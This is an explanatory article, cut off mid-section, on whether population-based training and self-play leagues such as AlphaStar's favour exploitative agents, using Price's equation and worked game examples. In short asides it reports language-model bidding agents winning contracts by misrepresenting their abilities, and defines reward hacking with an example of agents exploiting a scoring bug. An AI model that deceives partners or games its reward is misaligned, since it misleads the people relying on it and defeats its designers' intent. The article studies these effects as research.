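# Do population-based training and self-play leagues select for exploitative strategies?

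## What would it mean for a training population to select for exploitation?

Population-based training (PBT) and self-play leagues are machine-learning methods that train many agents in parallel. In PBT, a program scores the agents at intervals and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. In a self-play league, agents learn by playing one another and frozen versions of agents from earlier in training. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) explains that a central reason for using populations in competitive games was to produce agents that hold up against a range of opponents.

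PBT closely resembles natural selection, since variants compete and the successful ones are copied, and a league can include the same kind of copying. Natural selection has produced many cheats and parasites. Do training populations also favour agents that gain at others' expense? The question is hard to answer while "exploit" and "select for" each have several meanings.

### Agents, scores and games

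An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that takes in observations and outputs an action. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function that scores the consequences of each action, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total score. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the designer specifies only the goal and leaves the behaviour open, so even a simple reward can lead to intricate strategies. When several agents learn in one environment, each agent's reward also depends on what the others do, so a policy can do well against some opponents and poorly against others. In self-play, the opponents are copies or past versions of the agent.

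A population that copies its members also needs a fitness score, which determines which agents the program copies and need not equal the reward. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), who introduced PBT in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, require only that fitness correlate with the objective from which the networks learn. In their translation experiments, the program copied networks according to their BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine's output matches human translations, while each network learned by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights in small steps. Similarly, a game-playing agent could learn from its own winnings while the program copies the members of whichever team did best.

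How much an agent can take from others depends on the game. In a zero-sum game such as Go, one side's gain is the other's loss. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, all players succeed or fail together. Mixed-motive games fall between these, because players can gain by cooperating but each also has an incentive to take advantage of the others.

The donation game is about the simplest mixed-motive game. Each of two players decides whether to pay a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b. A player who pays cooperates, and a player who keeps the money defects. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent earns:

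| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 0 |

An agent scores 1 more by defecting, whatever its partner does, but two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. Suppose the agents meet at random and a share x of them cooperate. Cooperators then average 3x − 1 and defectors average 3x, so a program that copies agents according to their payoffs favours defectors whatever the value of x. The population's average payoff is 2x, which falls to zero as defectors take over.

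### Four things that go by the name of exploitation

In the mildest sense, exploiting an opponent means taking advantage of its mistakes. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 a round. This is simply good play, because players in a zero-sum game like this one have no reason to cooperate.

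Free-riding is different because the victim need not have made a mistake. A defector who collects 3 from a cooperator benefits from behaviour that would make both of them better off if both adopted it. McKee and colleagues studied a richer version, a game called Cleanup, in which five agents earn reward by picking apples. The apples grow only while somebody leaves the orchard to clean a nearby river, and each agent would do best to keep picking while others clean. Populations of 30 purely self-interested agents ended up with collective returns around zero, while populations built to value only others' rewards averaged about 564.

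Deception works through a false belief. In a version of the donation game where each player can promise to cooperate before moving, an agent that promises, is believed and then defects has gained from its partner's trust. The partner would have acted differently had it known the agent would defect. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) mentions another example, in which bidding agents won contracts by misrepresenting their abilities.

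Finally, an agent can game the score. Pilgrim and colleagues define reward hacking as achieving a specified reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. Suppose a bug in the donation game's scoring program credits the benefit twice whenever a player moves late. Agents that always moved late would rise in the ranking without taking points from any partner. The designer loses instead, so reward hacking fits awkwardly under "gaining at another's expense", and we can learn little from it about how agents treat one another. Likewise, a league whose players take advantage of every blunder would not be evidence about lying.

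An exploitative policy also differs from an exploitable one. A policy is exploitable if an opponent trained against it can beat it. Ding defines this precisely for two-player zero-sum games using the best response, which is the opponent's policy that does as well as possible against a given one. An equilibrium policy guarantees a player the value of the game against any opponent, and the exploitability of any other policy is how far below that value a best response can push its payoff. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero. Playing the three moves with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, the rock-heavy player has 0.25, and a player who always chooses paper has 1, since scissors beats it every time.

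So the paper player exploits one opponent and is easily exploited by another. An agent that always defects in the donation game is more worrying, because it gets 3 from every cooperator it meets and no opponent can push its payoff below 0. Training that makes agents harder to beat could therefore leave them just as exploitative as before.

The word "exploit" can mislead in PBT, where Jaderberg and colleagues used it for the step in which a poorly performing member of the population replaces its weights with those of a better one. (The step that then changes the copied settings is "explore".) The better member loses nothing by being copied. PBT used the same step in populations of translation networks and image generators, which had no opponents in the population to take advantage of.

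### Selection as a covariance

"Selected for" has an exact meaning in evolutionary theory, which comes from George Price and carries over to training without much trouble. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) says that a statement about selection has to specify the units that multiply, the population they belong to, the trait in question, and the fitness that drives the change. In a training population, the units are whole agents, and an agent's fitness is the relative number of copies it leaves.

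It is better to measure exploitation by testing every agent against the same partner than by counting actual victims. An agent that always defects takes nothing from partners who also defect, so a count of victims would make a population of pure free-riders look harmless. Let an agent's exploitation rate be the share of rounds in which it defects on a partner who always cooperates in the donation game. At a rate of 0.2, the agent's average payoff is 2.2 and its partner's is 1.4. At 0.6, the agent's rises to 2.6 and its partner's falls to 0.2.

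Write z for this rate and w for the number of copies an agent leaves, divided by the average number. An agent that stays in the population counts as one copy of itself. Price's equation is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where Δz̄ is the change in the population's average rate. The covariance is positive when agents with higher rates leave more copies, and that is what it means for selection to favour exploitation. The other term is the average change between an agent and its copies, with each agent weighted by the copies it leaves. Biologists call this transmission. In a training run it takes in both the random alterations that the program makes when it copies and whatever the copies go on to learn.

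The derivation takes only a few lines, which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sets out. Let q be an agent's share of the old population and q′ the share of the new population that descends from it, and let z′ be the average rate among those descendants. The change in the average is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z turns this into

Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

In the left-hand sum, every agent's rate stays fixed and only the shares change. Because q′ = wq, this sum equals the covariance. In the right-hand sum, the shares stay at their new values and only the rates change. These steps don't depend on genes or on a particular game or learning algorithm.

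Suppose there are four agents, A to D. The program overwrites B with a copy of D, and learning then lowers the defection rate of each of the four resulting agents by 0.15, perhaps because partners in the training games have begun to retaliate and defecting has become less rewarding.

| Agent | Exploitation rate | Copies left | Rate of each copy after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 |
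| B | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.6 | 2 | 0.45 |

The average rate at the start is 0.4. The average number of copies is 1, so w equals the number of copies in the table. Multiplying each rate by its copies gives 0.2, 0, 0.6 and 1.2, which average 0.5. Subtracting the product of the averages, 1 × 0.4, leaves a covariance of 0.1, so selection raises the mean rate from 0.4 to 0.5. Learning then lowers it by 0.15, to 0.35.

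Comparing only the first and last averages would correctly show that the agents had become less exploitative, but would miss that the copying favoured exploiters. One could just as easily infer selection among agents where there was none. If every agent had left exactly one copy and learning had raised each rate by 0.1, the average would also have gone from 0.4 to 0.5.

Learning can itself be seen as a kind of selection. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection and gradient descent fit a single mathematical form, in which a push toward better performance combines with a rescaling of each step, a bias and some noise. The line between the selection and transmission terms therefore depends on the choice of units. If the units are whole agents, the covariance measures the effect of copying, and any improvement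 inside a single network counts as transmission. This distinction matters in practice because an engineer can change the copying rule without changing the learning algorithm.

Another criticism is that the equation is true by definition and so explains nothing. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team. He replies that a child learning football does need to be told this. The equation defines selection, and a forecast needs a model of the particular case. The same seems to hold for training populations. Price's equation cannot predict whether a league will favour exploiters, but it does specify what someone would have to measure to find out.

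### What would count as evidence

Finding an exploitative agent in a league does not show that the league selects for exploitation. The agent may have started out exploitative, or it may have learned exploitation from its own rewards without being copied more often than other agents.

A positive covariance can also be due to chance. Suppose the program ignores the scores of the four agents above, picks one at random to overwrite, and copies one of the other three at random in its place. The covariance is +0.1, as in the worked example, one time in three, and −0.1 just as often. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, notes that chance may inflate the covariance. Gardner removes this effect by defining fitness as the average over all the ways the round might have gone, which makes the expected covariance zero under random copying. Biologists call the chance movement drift, and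 *A stochastic version of the Price equation* describes how it shrinks toward zero as the population grows. Training populations often have only a few dozen agents or fewer, so drift could explain much of what one sees in a single run.

To check whether selection caused a change, researchers can repeat the training with agents copied at random and everything else unchanged, over enough runs to average out chance. Any consistent shift in these runs comes from learning or from how the program alters its copies. Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral condition of this kind in a simulated market of language-model agents.

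Even when chance is ruled out, a positive covariance between exploitation and copying doesn't show that exploitation caused the copying. Suppose the agents with high exploitation rates are also the quickest at finding apples, and the program copies the agents with the most apples. The covariance will be positive even if exploiting others brought in no apples. Frank (2026) stresses in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that the algebra alone only describes a change. A causal claim requires a what-if comparison, with a choice of what to hold fixed.

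An engineer can make that comparison in a training run by changing the selection rule. In the donation game, the program might score each agent by the pair's total payoff instead of the agent's own. Two cooperators then score 4, a mixed pair 2 and two defectors 0, so cooperating adds 2 to an agent's score whatever the partner does, whereas before it subtracted 1. If exploitation had been spreading because it raised an agent's own payoff, it should now put agents at a disadvantage. If it spreads as before, some other trait of those agents was causing them to be copied.

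*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) includes both kinds of comparison. Its players are language models in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must jointly contribute enough to reach a target or risk losing what its members have kept. With that risk at 90%, groups reached the target in 76% of games when models were selected at random, but in only 47% when they were selected for their payoffs relative to the rest of their group. Selection within a single group favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to the other members. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead. These models no longer won when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidates, so the free-rider's success depended on the population and the copying rule.

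## How do these methods choose opponents and copy winners?

PBT began as a way to tune neural networks and did not originally need opponents. Self-play supplies them but does not require copying winners. DeepMind combined the two methods in 2018 to train agents for the video game Capture the Flag. AlphaStar, its later system for the strategy game StarCraft II, eventually used an elaborate method to choose opponents, without copying winners.

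### Population-based training

A neural network trains under settings that its learning algorithm does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Engineers call these settings hyperparameters. Good values often change during a run, and PBT searches for them while the networks train. Each member of the population starts with its own weights and hyperparameters, then repeats a loop that Jaderberg and colleagues divide into five operations:

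1. Step: update the weights under the current hyperparameters.
2. Eval: measure the member's fitness, for example its average reward over its last ten episodes.
3. Ready: check whether the member has trained for long enough since its last change. In the game experiments this took between one and ten million steps.
4. Exploit: compare the member with others and, if it is weak, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a stronger one.
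5. Explore: alter the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and continue training from the copied weights.

The exploit step can follow several rules. Truncation selection ranks the population, and a member in the bottom fifth copies a random member of the top fifth. In a binary tournament, a member picks another at random and copies it if the other has a higher score. Each member goes through the loop at its own pace, so there are no generations.

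The copies keep everything the stronger network has learned. *AlphaStar* (Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius, 2019) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. An agent that learns to take advantage of its partners can therefore pass on the habit immediately.

Truncation selection has a simple effect on the average exploitation rate. Suppose the whole bottom fifth copies at once. Members of the top fifth then leave two copies each on average, counting themselves, while those in the middle leave one and those at the bottom leave none. The covariance in Price's equation comes to

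0.2 × (z̄ of the top fifth − z̄ of the bottom fifth)

If the highest scorers have an average exploitation rate of 0.6 and the lowest scorers 0.2, one round of copying raises the population's average by 0.08. If the two groups exploit equally, copying does not change the average, however much better the top group scores.

Copying can also move a population toward an outcome that no member's own reward specifies. Jaderberg and colleagues show this with two networks, each with two adjustable numbers, a and b, that start at 0.9. Fitness is 1.2 − (a² + b²), but one network's reward depends only on a and the other's only on b. Trained separately, each network brings one number to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, so both finish with a fitness of about 0.4. When the weaker network copies the stronger every four steps and slightly alters its own reward, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the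 improvement comes from the copying. By the same logic, a population could drift into exploitation if the fitness score favors it, even when the members' own rewards do not.

The method is greedy, which makes small populations unreliable. Jaderberg and colleagues found that with ten members or fewer, results varied more and were often worse, because the population could settle on a mediocre solution and lose the variety it needed to find a better one. Populations of 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains. The researchers also note that agents that get lucky while exploring are quickly copied, which they consider a benefit because the whole population gets the discovery.

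### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues applied PBT to 30 agents that played with and against one another (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). In their version of Capture the Flag, two teams of two try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base as many times as they can in five minutes. The map changes each game, and the agents see only the pixels on screen. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games.

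To set up a game, the program picked one agent at random and then drew three more of similar skill. It measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which convert a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. If x is the first agent's chance of beating another, that other agent's weight in the draw was proportional to

exp(−(x − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6

An agent that the first player would beat 75% of the time was about a third as likely to be picked as an equally strong one, and an agent it would beat 90% of the time was about 6% as likely. The program favored close matches because agents learn more from games with uncertain results. It then split the four players into teams at random, so the same rule selected both partners and rivals.

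Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing because that signal was too rare. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged by an opponent. The values started random, and PBT adjusted them. At intervals, the program compared an agent with another from the population and used their ratings to estimate whether a team of two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. If the agent was too weak, it copied the stronger one's policy, reward table and hyperparameters. Most inherited values had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent then played 1,000 games before it could change again.

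Agents thus learned from their private rewards, but the program chose which ones to copy by whether their teams won. Under the game's default scoring, a player gets 6 points for capturing a flag and 5 when a teammate does, so an agent that learned from these points would have a small incentive to carry the flag itself even when its teammate was better placed. If that habit made the team lose more games, copying would make it less common and would favour reward tables that valued the two events more equally.

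The trained agents won more often than strong human players on maps that neither had seen before. Two professional game testers, playing as a team against two agents, won only 25% of games after twelve hours of practice. But on one fixed map, they learned to win consistently within six hours by charting the routes the agents used most and avoiding them. Even agents that had trained with a varied population could still be exploited by opponents who could study them.

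### Self-play and fictitious self-play

In naive self-play, an agent plays against its own current policy. The opponent improves as the agent does, so the games stay evenly matched from beginner to expert level. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this as a natural curriculum, and the method has produced superhuman players of chess and Go.

The main drawback of training against the agent's current policy is forgetting. Suppose an agent's current policy in rock-paper-scissors favours rock. Training against it teaches the agent to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new policy beats the one before, yet the agent is as easy to beat as when it started. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* compares this to an agent chasing its tail.

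Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, breaks the cycle by having each player respond to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Fictitious self-play applies this to learning agents, which train against an equal mixture of all their past policies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose history is a single rock should play paper. After one rock and one paper, paper is still best. After one rock and three papers, scissors earns 0.5 a round and paper only 0.25, so the agent switches. The runs of each move get longer, and each move's share of the whole history approaches a third. This mix is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Only the average converges, though, because the latest policy is still a single move that another move beats every time.

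To play well, an agent therefore has to store its average policy. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, used two networks. One learned a best response to the other agents' past behaviour, and the other learned to imitate the agent's own past best responses, which gave the agent its average policy. During training, the agent followed the first network about a tenth of the time. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, this method approached a Nash equilibrium, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning did not converge.

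Training against old policies wastes some games, because many of those policies are too weak to teach the agent anything. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a four-player card game, agents trained against their current policy won 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 40.6% for agents trained against earlier versions. The training runs were short, and the study suggests that the variety of opponents might help in longer ones.

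The mathematical guarantee for fictitious play covers two-player zero-sum games and a few other classes. In a single round of the donation game, defecting always yields a higher payoff, so an agent that learns from its own payoff learns to defect whether it plays against its current self, its past selves or a pool of unconditional cooperators. The choice of opponents can change what an agent learns only when the best response depends on the opponent, as in a repeated game where a partner can retaliate.

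### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious self-play weights all past policies equally. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), that lets the designer choose any rule for weighting them. PSRO keeps a set of policies for each player and repeats three steps, which *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) calls complete, solve and expand.

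The program completes the payoff table by playing the stored policies against one another and recording their average scores. It then treats the table as a small game in which each move is the choice of a whole policy, and solves that game for a mixture of policies. Finally, it trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the mixture and adds that policy to the set.

In rock-paper-scissors, with the Nash equilibrium as the mixture, if PSRO starts with only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the set, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next policy is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. PSRO therefore stops after three policies, while naive self-play would cycle through them forever.

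Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are special cases that differ only in whom the learner meets:

| Method | Opponents of the learning policy |
|---|---|
| Independent learning, as in naive self-play | The policies that are learning at the moment |
| Iterated best response | The most recently stored policy |
| Fictitious play | All stored policies equally |
| Double oracle | A Nash equilibrium of the stored policies |

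The equilibrium mixture has a weakness of its own. It may give some stored policies no weight at all, so the learner gets no practice against them and may do badly if it ever meets one. Lanctot and colleagues therefore kept a minimum probability for every policy. One of their ways of finding the mixture uses replicator dynamics, the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory. The share x of a policy changes at the rate

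x × (the policy's payoff − the average payoff)

so policies that score above average gain ground. This is selection in Price's sense, but it acts only on how often the learner meets each policy. A successful policy becomes a more common opponent. It does not become an ancestor, because in the basic method each new policy learns from scratch.

This difference is not always clear from the terminology. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) calls PSRO a "population based training method", although no agent in it overwrites another. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* points out that PSRO's guarantees do not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. Fictitious play's guarantees have the same limit, which excludes most games where agents could gain by cooperating.

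### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases, and each sees only part of the map. Strategies often beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so agents that learn new strategies through self-play are prone to forgetting how to beat earlier ones. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league of twelve learning agents that ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players, most of them frozen copies. Every agent started from a network trained to imitate human games. The basic reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus terms that kept play close to human strategies.

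The league had three kinds of agent. Main agents were supposed to beat every opponent and were the ones that later played against humans. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and stored players | Main agents, including earlier versions when the current ones are too strong | All stored players |
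| When the program stores a copy | At fixed intervals | On beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit | On beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit |
| Reset to the starting network | Never | After every stored copy | After a stored copy, with a 25% chance |

Vinyals and colleagues write that the three kinds of agent differ only in whom they play, when the program stores them and how likely they are to be reset. A main exploiter becomes an exploiter because of its opponents. It gets the same reward of 1 for a win as a main agent, but it needs to beat only three players, so a trick that would fail against the rest of the league is good enough.

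Main agents played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against stored players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, those games went to self-play.

To choose among stored players, the program used prioritised fictitious self-play. If agent A is learning, its chance of meeting a stored player B is

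f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over every candidate C, including B. The function f turns A's chance of winning, x, into a weight. The default was f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that A tends to lose to, and a larger p makes the preference stronger. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents near A's own level, and the league used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

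Suppose A has three possible opponents, which it beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 1, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They add up to 1.5, so A meets the three in 7%, 33% and 60% of its games. With x(1 − x), the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, and the shares are 21%, 58% and 21%. The table compares these shares with those from equal sampling, two other values of p and the rule from Capture the Flag.

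| Rule | A wins 90% | A wins 50% | A wins 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances (fictitious self-play) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)^½ | 16% | 36% | 48% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Capture the Flag | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The default rule matters most when a dangerous opponent is rare. In a league with 99 players that A beats 90% of the time and one exploiter that beats A 90% of the time, A meets the exploiter in 1% of its games if all opponents are equally likely. A can ignore it, because losing every one of those games would barely lower A's average. The exploiter's share rises to about 8% with p = 1 and 45% with p = 2, so A has to learn to counter it. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as aiming for the best result against the toughest opponent, whereas fictitious self-play aims for the best average result.

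### Reward, opponents and copying

These methods shape behaviour through the reward in each game, the choice of opponents, and the replacement of one agent with a copy of another. The methods in the table below differ in how they use these three mechanisms.

| | Reward for learning | Opponents | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBT for translation | Accuracy on training text | None | By translation score |
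| Capture the Flag | Evolved values for 13 events | Agents of similar skill | By estimated chance of a team win |
| Fictitious self-play | Own payoff | All past versions equally | None |
| PSRO | Own payoff | Mixture computed from the payoff table | None |
| AlphaStar's league | Win or loss, plus imitation of humans | By role and past results | None; exploiters return to the start |

In Price's equation, the effects of the reward and the opponents appear in the transmission term, and the effect of copying appears in the covariance. The choice of opponents can also affect the covariance, because an agent's score depends on which opponents it has played. For example, pairing a defector with cooperators in the donation game raises the defector's score, so the defector is more likely to be copied.

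Capture the Flag and AlphaStar treat a successful agent in nearly opposite ways. In Capture the Flag, a successful agent's network overwrites a weaker one, and both copies keep learning. When a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league reaches its 70% win rate, the program freezes a copy and resets the live agent to the network that imitates humans, so later exploiters inherit none of its strategies. The main agents play the frozen copy often while it beats them, and less often once they learn to counter it. The exploiters in AlphaStar's league are poor evidence that competition produces exploiters, because the designers put them there and kept replacing them.

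An earlier AlphaStar, which beat two professional players in December 2018, was closer to PBT. DeepMind's January post *AlphaStar* (2019) says that in this version, new competitors branched off from existing ones and could receive different learning objectives. Arulkumaran and colleagues interpret the system as PBT combined with competition between evolving agents. DeepMind's post does not explain how the program chose which competitors to branch. If it chose them without regard to their results, the branching would have produced only drift.

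Many recent leagues have only one learner and copy nothing. The fighting-game agent in *FootsiesGym* (2026) plays its current self in 80% of games and its past versions in the rest, weighted by (1 − x)^½. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), prioritised fictitious self-play picks opponents from the learner's snapshots and one strong outside agent. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes 75% of a racing agent's opponents from the agent's past versions and the rest from 20 fixed policies, some of which ignore other racers. Such leagues do not select among learning agents, so if the learner becomes exploitative, the cause has to be its reward, its opponents or the way it learns.

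## Does league training in win-or-lose games produce exploiters or robust players?

In a win-or-lose game, exploiting an opponent just means taking advantage of its mistakes. A league can train both specialists in this and players with few weaknesses, and its designers choose which to use afterwards. AlphaStar's designers chose the main agents and used the exploiters only for training.

### Why cycles reward narrow strategies

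A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In such a game, an agent that beats the best player also beats everyone else. In a non-transitive game, C may beat A, so an agent can defeat the best player with a strategy that loses to many weaker ones. In StarCraft II, a rush (an early attack with cheap units) can beat a player who has invested heavily in the economy but fail against one who has built defences.

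Exploiters in AlphaStar's league were narrow in this way. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors trios, in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games and the last beat the first at the same rate. About 3,000,000 of these trios included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The number of exploiters in the league can't explain this gap. If a third of the stored players had been main agents, about one trio in 27 would have consisted entirely of main agents by chance.

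Training for the best average result can leave a player vulnerable to a rare strategy. Suppose a league has nine ordinary players and one rusher, and a learning agent can open each game greedily or cautiously. The greedy opening wins 95% of games against ordinary players but only 5% against the rusher. The cautious opening wins 80% against both types. If the agent meets all ten players equally often, the greedy opening wins 86% of games on average, so the agent learns to use it every time. Any opponent that copies the rusher will beat the agent 95% of the time.

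AlphaStar's matchmaking favoured opponents that the agent tended to lose to, so an agent that opens greedily more often also meets the rusher more often. Switching from a cautious to a greedy opening raises the agent's win rate by 15 percentage points against each of the nine ordinary players and lowers it by 75 points against the rusher. The two openings do equally well when the rusher is 9 × 15 / 75 = 1.8 times as likely to be picked as each ordinary player. If each opponent is weighted by the agent's chance of losing to it, 1 − x, learning settles at this ratio, with the agent opening greedily in about 16% of games.

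| Weight of each opponent | Greedy openings | Wins against ordinary players | Wins against the rusher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| 1 − x | 16% | 82% | 68% | 81% |
| (1 − x)² | 7% | 81% | 75% | 80% |
| Best possible worst case | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Favouring hard opponents thus lowers the agent's performance by five or six points on average and removes most of the weakness. But the rule can only choose among opponents the league already has, so some agent must discover the rush first. AlphaStar's league included exploiters to discover such strategies.

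### What the exploiters added to AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues tested whether the exploiters helped by running ablations, experiments that leave out one part of a system at a time. These runs were shorter than the full training run and used a single map and one of the game's three races. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824.

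The whole league also became harder to exploit. Vinyals and colleagues measured this by relative population performance, the expected result when two leagues play their equilibrium mixtures of players against each other. It rose from 6% to 35% with main exploiters, and to 62% with both main and league exploiters. Adding players to a league can't lower its score on this measure, so part of the rise may come from the exploiters themselves. The Elo ratings are better evidence because they cover only the main agents. But the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from a full league, and main agents that had trained with league exploiters had practised against that sort of opponent.

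The matchmaking rule mattered too. In the ablations below, the researchers trained main agents without exploiters. They measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the run.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past players, with hard ones favoured | 1273 | 70% |
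| Half current agents, half past players with hard ones favoured | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced strong agents that forgot how to beat some of their past versions. At a typical point in training, at least one earlier version could beat the agent more often than not. Playing only past versions prevented most of the forgetting, but the agents ended up much weaker. Favouring hard opponents added 130 Elo points over equal sampling and made almost no difference to forgetting. Combining self-play with hard past opponents produced the strongest agents and the least forgetting.

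In the full league, the main exploiters performed worse as training went on. The main agents also got better at beating a separate set of opponents trained to follow 17 particular strategies. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on Battle.net, the game's online service. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable the agents would be if opponents played them repeatedly. They stopped an earlier round of testing when AlphaStar's anonymity broke down, although its rating was still rising.

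### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

Another possible explanation for the exploiters' decline is that they became worse at finding weaknesses that were still there. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that replays of AlphaStar's games show top human players beating it easily with uncommon strategies, such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack that uses defensive cannons as weapons. When the Tencent researchers rebuilt AlphaStar's league, their exploiters also gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suggest that as the main agent improves, exploiters have more trouble finding a winning strategy by searching freely through everything the game allows.

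A small league can fail much earlier. In *TStarBot-X*, another Tencent team, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), copied AlphaStar's design with one main agent and four exploiters, and trained them on about a thirtieth as much data per second as AlphaStar. In several runs, the main agent, which was supposed to become robust, settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the league as a whole used few types of unit. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little.

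They then started some exploiters from networks trained on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. Others resumed training from past exploiters and could build on their strategies, which AlphaStar's main exploiters could not do. After 57 days of training, the agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert human players. Each player had at most 13 games in which to look for a weakness.

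Huang and colleagues kept some exploiters like AlphaStar's and added others that each had a build order, a sequence of buildings and units taken from a human game. They rewarded these new exploiters for following the build order as well as for winning. Some started as copies of the current main agent and refined a strategy that already worked well for it. Others started from the network that imitates humans and learned strategies that the main agent carried out badly. The researchers also trained every agent to predict its opponent's strategy and to scout for information.

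They compared their main agent with the main agent from their rebuilt AlphaStar league after ten days of training with the same computing power. Each agent played 100 games against every stored player from both leagues.

| Main agent from | Average win rate | Win rate against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar league | 70% | 1% |
| Huang and colleagues' league | 84% | 44% |

The averages differ by only 14 points, but the first agent won almost no games against at least one opponent. The comparison does not separate the effect of the new exploiters from the effect of predicting opponents. In five-day runs that tested the parts separately, exploiters with chosen build orders improved robustness more than exploiters with random ones.

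Huang and colleagues also ran the repeated test that AlphaStar had not faced. Three professionals each played the main agent 20 times and were encouraged to try different strategies and look for weaknesses. The agent beat one of them 12–8 and drew 10–10 with the other two. The researchers conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it continually. But the agent led all three players early on, and its win rate fell as they learned about it. It lost most of the later games in the two drawn matches, so it might have done worse in a longer match.

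In all three StarCraft projects, the designers used exploitation as a training tool and did not rely on the exploiters to play well in general. An exploiter used against humans would probably have had one dangerous strategy and many weaknesses.

### Training a new adversary

A stricter test of robustness is to freeze an agent and train a new opponent to beat it. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used this test to compare self-play with training against a population. In the method they describe, one protagonist learns against n opponents that differ only in their random starting weights, and the opponents learn against the protagonist. Despite the paper's title, the method does not copy successful agents.

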